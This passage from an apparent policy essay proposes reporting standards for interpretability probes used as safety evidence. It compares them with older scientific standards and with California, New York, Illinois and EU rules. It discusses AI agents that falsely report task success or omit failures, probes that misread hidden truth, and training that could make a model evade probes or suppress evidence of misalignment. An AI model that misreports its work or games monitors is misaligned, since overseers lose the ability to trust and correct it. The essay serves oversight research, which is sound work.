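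The text classifier measures how many false reports can be caught without looking inside the model, which the comparison with random weights doesn't show. A program could catch many of them, because a transcript contains both the tool's error message and the model's claim of success. Barez and colleagues raise the general question of whether other methods could do such safety tasks just as well. Here the probe caught 72 per cent of false reports and the classifier 55 per cent, so the internal readings added something, but much less than the comparison with random weights suggests.

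Heron 3's probe passed its registered test on new tasks but not in unfamiliar applications, where the lower end of the interval is 50 per cent. The safety case should therefore cover only the applications that the team tested. Other probes have done much worse on data unlike their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. But one of them, trained on an unusual form of lying, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on five other types of true and false statement.

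The first assumption in the report addresses the possibility that a probe scores well by reading something other than its intended target. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained a model to tell a secret number, 0 or 1, to an ally and the opposite number to a rival. With allies, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be reading either one. When tested on conversations with rivals, such a probe detected the truth with an AUROC of 0.006. It ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, which could look like evidence that the model had hidden the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the number perfectly from the same activations, though they also had about twice as many training examples. The experiment shows that a team must include cases in which the competing explanations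 disagree. For Heron 3, these are the tasks in which an action failed and the model admitted it. The experiment does not show that a probe can read what a model believes, because the prompt stated the number outright.

Readers can also use the report to estimate roughly how often Heron 3 makes false reports. Suppose the probe raises 70 alarms during 100,000 real tasks, and reviewers confirm six of them after checking the records. At a detection rate of 72 per cent, there were probably about eight false reports. Allowing for chance in both the confirmed count and the detection rate, there could have been as many as about 20. If the second assumption holds, this estimate would support a claim in a safety case that false reports of success occur in fewer than about one in 5,000 tasks of the kind the team tested, but it would provide almost no evidence about omissions.

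Some of the artefacts are too sensitive to publish. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests three tiers for biological safety tests: public, shared within trusted networks, and private. The Heron 3 team uses only the first two, because nobody outside the company could check evidence in the third. The deposited records must also contain enough detail. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored four sets of agent records on how well someone could reconstruct the agent's decisions from them. The scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and none of the records contained everything needed to replay a decision under different conditions.

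### Objections to standardising now

Some researchers think it is too early for standards. Barez and colleagues count evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems, and a standard written now might lock in a poor method. This is a good argument against a fixed AUROC floor, which rests on a few published deception probes and would not guarantee a useful detector, but it is a much weaker argument against disclosure. MIAME appeared when every laboratory normalised its data differently, and it did not prescribe a method. Lin and Liu make a similar point about their own rule, which only requires authors to state what their experiments already assume. None of the nine items would become wrong if researchers replaced SAEs with something better.

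The burden on researchers is a more practical concern. Reuel and colleagues observe that people have often not adopted documentation that requires them to fill in new forms. Their system accepts incomplete records and gathers much of the information automatically. Software could likewise log every probe a team trains, which would cover the third and fourth items with little extra work. The null baseline and transfer tests need extra experiments, so it makes sense to require the full list only when a result supports a safety claim.

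A completed list could also give false assurance. McCaslin and colleagues say that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests or risk judgements are badly flawed, and that nobody should use the standard to decide whether a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu call a version of this worry the strongest objection to their pilot, since a probe result can be reproducible without capturing what keeps the model safe. They rely on agreement between three lines of evidence, which helps only if the lines can fail separately. If all three use test cases in which every false report follows a failed action, they could agree on the wrong property.

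Reviewers can reduce this risk by looking at what each answer implies instead of adding up a score. A report on Heron 3 with eight items complete and no transfer results would score 89 per cent, but its readers would not know that the probe misses nine out of ten omissions. Someone also has to check the answers, since researchers reporting clinical trials sometimes ticked CONSORT items that their papers did not address.

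The third objection is that developers could train models to pass the tests. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company could train a model to produce the activations a probe detects, even if those activations had no bearing on the model's behavior in use. This can also happen by accident. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes' average AUROC outside their training domain fell to 0.376 after further training that did not target the probes. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next, so the developer would have to repeat the tests after each round of training.

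Deliberate training against a probe is harder to rule out. The developer built the probe, so publishing it adds little risk that the developer will train against it, but the test tasks can stay secret. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, forbids companies to train on its evaluations and reports only summary scores to keep developers from working on individual tasks. A company could still train on similar tasks of its own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes an analysis of whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. For Heron 3, an outside evaluator would need to see the training records to verify the third assumption, because the evaluator could not tell from the probe's scores or the secret tasks whether the developer had used the probe in training.

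## Who enforced the older standards and who could enforce one for interpretability

The table compares the five older cases.

| Case | What authors had to provide | When | Who could refuse or punish | Who checked | Measured effect | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (MIAME) | Data, sample details, protocols | At publication | Journals | Editors and archives, mainly for completeness | No comparison with earlier papers; outsiders reproduced 2 of 18 results and parts of 6 more | Journals published papers with missing data |
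| Genetic association | A p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ and a replication | At publication | Journals | Referees and other research groups | 54% of 5,469 known associations replicated in one later test | Candidate-gene studies continued |
| Trial reports (CONSORT) | Methods and a count of participants | At publication | Journals | Usually nobody | 45% of trials in endorsing journals described concealment, against 22% elsewhere | Checklists did not match the papers |
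| Trial registration | Planned outcomes, then results | Before the trial, then within a year of its end | Journals (no registration), the FDA (no results) | Mostly outside researchers | Registrations rose 73% in five months | 87% of papers in one audit had undeclared discrepancies; many results are missing |
| Crystallography | Atomic positions and diffraction data | At publication | The archive and journals | Software, then referees | New crystal structures with data rose from 94% to all of them | Invented data stayed in the archive for years |

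In crystallography and CONSORT, the evidence fits a pattern in which rules held best where an archive or regulator checked submissions and worst where journals only endorsed them. The other cases fit this pattern less well. The FDA has more power than any journal or archive in the table, yet by July 2026 it had listed no penalties for missing trial results. The genome-wide threshold became the norm even though no archive or regulator enforced it.

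A better explanation is that people complied when they still needed something from the enforcer. Crystallographers needed a PDB code to publish, and from 2008 the archive would not issue one without the diffraction data. Investigators registered their trials because they needed a registry entry to publish in the leading medical journals. After a trial ends, its sponsor needs nothing more from the registry, and sponsors posted only 41 per cent of results on time. Posting results is also more work than registering, which may explain part of the difference.

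Enforcement also depended on how easily someone could spot a breach. An editor can see at a glance that a paper lacks an accession number or that its p-value is too high, whereas the COMPare team spent hours checking each trial for switched outcomes.

Five cases cannot establish either point. They differ in many other ways, such as how tightly physics limits which results are plausible, and they share no measure of success to rank them by. All five are also well-known standards that survived, so the comparison leaves out any that journals adopted and then forgot. In crystallography, 94 per cent of new structures already came with data before the archive required it, so the archive's refusals can account for only the last few percentage points.

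The randomised journal experiments are better evidence. Asking authors for a checklist barely helped when nobody compared it with the paper. Having an expert check each paper clearly helped, though only in one very small trial. These results suggest, but do not prove, that an interpretability standard will need someone who reads the submissions and can withhold something the developer wants.

### Conferences and company reports

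Conferences and journals are the obvious first candidates to enforce a standard. They could refuse interpretability papers that have no code, no null baseline or no section on assumptions, and reviewers could quickly spot these omissions. Checking whether the code produces the reported numbers takes longer, although AI agents can now do much of that work.

This would reach only researchers who want a conference to accept their work. Lan and colleagues point out that open online communities, including forums and chat servers, have produced many advances in interpretability. Criticisms and failed replications are often buried in the same places or in private correspondence. Lan and colleagues also worry that a central authority could impose standards for opaque reasons, which is partly why they prefer guidelines that anyone can challenge.

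Company reports are a bigger gap in enforcement. A developer that describes a probe in a system card decides what to include and when to publish, and no editor can send the report back. A conference might hold the paper that introduced the probe to a high standard but have no say over the system card that later relies on it. The enforcer for company reports would have to be a government, a customer or an evaluator whose approval the developer needs.

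### What the laws require

Three American states and the European Union have rules for developers of the most advanced models. The table summarises the duties most relevant to interpretability evidence.

| Rule | Start | What large developers publish | Outside check | Internal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | None required, but reports must say how far outside evaluators were involved | Not mentioned |
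| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | The same | Not mentioned |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Annual independent audit | Not mentioned in the publication or audit rules |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Outside evaluators, with exemptions | Reasoning traces, as one optional example |

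The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model that reached the same abilities with computing below that threshold would not be covered.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its summaries by the time it releases a model. The text in *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the results of risk assessments but does not say what evidence should support them. A company could comply by writing that its interpretability team found no sign of hidden goals. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

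New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law leaves out an outside audit included in earlier drafts. The law does create something like the PDB's power to refuse. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. So far the statement must list only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day. But the state office in charge can prescribe what the statement contains and can consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably ask for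 a probe's error rates without a new law.

Illinois is the first state to require audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed act, the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

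The Illinois audit covers a company's internal controls and its compliance with the act's framework and publication rules. A company with poor probes could pass because it followed its own procedures. But the audited rules also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so if a company reports that a probe found no deception, an auditor could reasonably ask how often the probe misses it. The first audits are more than a year away, so it is not yet known whether auditors will read their task this broadly.

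All three state laws offer another way to enforce a standard. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, and a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. If a standards body adopted a reporting list for interpretability and a company wrote it into its framework, the state's attorney general could sue the company for ignoring it. The risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

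### The European code

The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. It has the most detailed scientific requirements of the four. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI means general-purpose AI, expects rigorous model evaluations to have three properties:

- **internal validity**, meaning that the results are accurate in the test setting;
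- **external validity**, meaning that they are a fair guide to behaviour outside it;
- **reproducibility**, meaning that others get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Its examples of how to show internal validity include large enough samples, statistical power, control of confounding factors, blinded labelling and keeping test data out of training, which would be familiar from the older fields. One example mentions reasoning traces that represent the model's "inner workings". A reasoning trace is text the model writes, and it can omit things that the activations reveal. The list does not name probes, patching or activations, though most of its examples, as worded, would apply to a probe.

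A company can show that its evaluations are reproducible by securely giving the data, code and methods to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. This would be a form of deposition in which the regulator, rather than a public archive, holds the evidence. Companies can also show reproducibility in other ways, such as a successful peer review, so the code of practice does not guarantee that the AI Office receives the files. If the office asks, companies must give it a detailed description of their evaluations and results.

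The code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The second exemption could matter a lot for interpretability, because few outside organisations have experience checking internal evidence.

The Commission has stronger powers than the states. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls, all due to start on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. A recall takes away something a company wants, much as the PDB's refusal did, but it comes after release, when many customers may already depend on the model.

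Using these powers takes skilled staff. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter called for a team of 100 in the Commission's AI safety unit, with faster recruitment and higher pay. Their statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, assumes that the chapter will apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. With so few companies, a regulator could spend weeks on each major report, which makes close checking more practical than it was for a large journal such as *PLOS ONE*.

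### Studying a secret product that keeps changing

Different laboratories can study the same protein, so when Chang's group published a wrong structure for MsbA, a rival group could crystallise a related protein and show the error. The drugs tested in trials are often commercial products, but their composition is fixed, and the FDA sees the protocol and results before approving them. By contrast, only the developer of a closed AI model has its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and no competitor can recreate them from scratch.

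The model may also change before anyone finishes checking it. Further training can break a probe, and a developer may withdraw the version the probe was tested on. The laws require companies to keep records. In Illinois, for instance, a developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. But rerunning a probe also requires the exact weights, so a deposition rule for interpretability would need to make the developer preserve them.

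There are several ways around the secrecy, and each has a cost.

**Open-weight models.** Researchers can publish their methods with results on models that anyone can download. Outsiders can then rerun everything, including the null baseline, and try the method on new cases. But the evidence concerns a different model, so the transfer risk remains. Downloadable weights would also let anyone try to disable a model's refusals, and Seth and Sankarapu warn that a method for finding the components behind those refusals could help them do it.

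A developer can offer controlled access, letting approved outsiders see activations under a confidentiality agreement. Researchers apply to an archive for individual DNA records, but an evaluator of a closed model must ask the company whose claim is in question. That company can limit the evaluator's time and tools and restrict what the evaluator publishes. Deeper access also increases the risk of leaks.

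A secure enclave lets an outsider rerun the analysis while keeping the weights secret. Seth and Sankarapu imagine that by 2028 a company could attach a certificate from a 72-hour enclave audit to its EU submission. The certificate would state the probe's AUROC, the effect of disabling the components, and a digital fingerprint of the computing environment, which would help show which software produced the numbers. The extra computing is still prohibitive for the largest models, and the outsider has less freedom to explore because the pilot uses the developer's code. A rerun would catch a misreported number but could miss mislabelled test cases like those at Duke.

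**Outside evaluators.** An evaluator that designs its own tests can look for mistakes that rerunning the original analysis would repeat. Some evaluators already have working relationships with developers. Seth and Sankarapu report that Britain's AISI tested more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025 and had some access to internals for a subset. Most evaluators' published evidence is behavioural, and adding interpretability would require access, new staff and new tools. The organisations Seth and Sankarapu list are mainly American and British, so relying on them would give a few institutions in two countries a large say over models used everywhere.

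Evaluators also need to control which evidence they see. Duke's outside reviewers endorsed the faulty tests without seeing Baggerly's report, which the university had withheld. An evaluator of an AI model could be misled in the same way if the company chose which transcripts and training records to share.

A team could combine these options by publishing its method on an open model, rerunning the agreed analysis on the closed model in an enclave, and letting an evaluator add secret test cases. That would be expensive, so it makes most sense for the few results on which a release decision depends.

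### Comparing the rules with evaluators' access

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure the gap between the access that current rules presuppose and the access that evaluators have. They listed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, including one vetoed bill and the companies' own safety frameworks. For each, they estimated the level of access needed to produce the evidence it accepts, and compared that with the highest level routinely available to outside evaluators under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025.

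Their scale has five levels:

1. Behavioural access, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs.
2. Documents as well, such as system cards and descriptions of the training data.
3. "Grey-box" access to activations or other internal readings.
4. "White-box" access to the weights, training data and training process.
5. Access through a government's legal authority.

They coded an instrument green if evaluators had enough access, amber if a controlled-access scheme could provide the missing access, and red if it would require access that evaluators do not have at scale. Sixteen of the 21 were amber and three were red: California's SB 53, the state's earlier bill SB 1047 (which was vetoed), and the part of the EU AI Act on human oversight and conformity checks. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was partly green. One United Nations resolution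 had no rating.

The EU's oversight rule requires that people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but sets no test of whether an interpretation is correct. A company could supply a coloured map of the words that supposedly influenced the model and appear to comply, even if the map did not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The comparison has weaknesses, many of which Seth and Sankarapu admit. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the primary legal text and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. They had to use judgement to decide what access evaluators should be able to get. They have no data over time to support their claim that the gap is widening. Some of the gap may be deliberate, because regulators often ask companies to document a sound process when nobody can verify the outcome.

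They also say SB 53 has no civil penalties, although the law allows up to $1 million per violation and was one of the four instruments they checked against the legal text. They rate SB 53 red and the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful models amber, even though they code both as assuming only behavioural access and documents. The red rating depends on reading SB 53 as requiring proof that a model has no hidden objectives. The law requires developers to assess risks such as a model evading control, and to publish summaries, but it does not set that standard of proof.

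The colours are therefore a poor guide to which law has the largest gap. The evidence better supports the narrower finding that outside evaluators usually lack the internal access needed to check a claim about hidden objectives. METR's reviews are consistent with this, since METR did them without access to activations.

Seth and Sankarapu suggest that lawmakers could also close some of the gap by changing the claims. Singapore's toolkit did best because it concentrates on properties that ordinary tests can measure, such as bias and robustness to specified inputs. A law could accept behavioural tests for claims about such properties and require different evidence for a claim that a model has no hidden objective. If no evaluator could check that evidence, the developer would have to report the question as unresolved.
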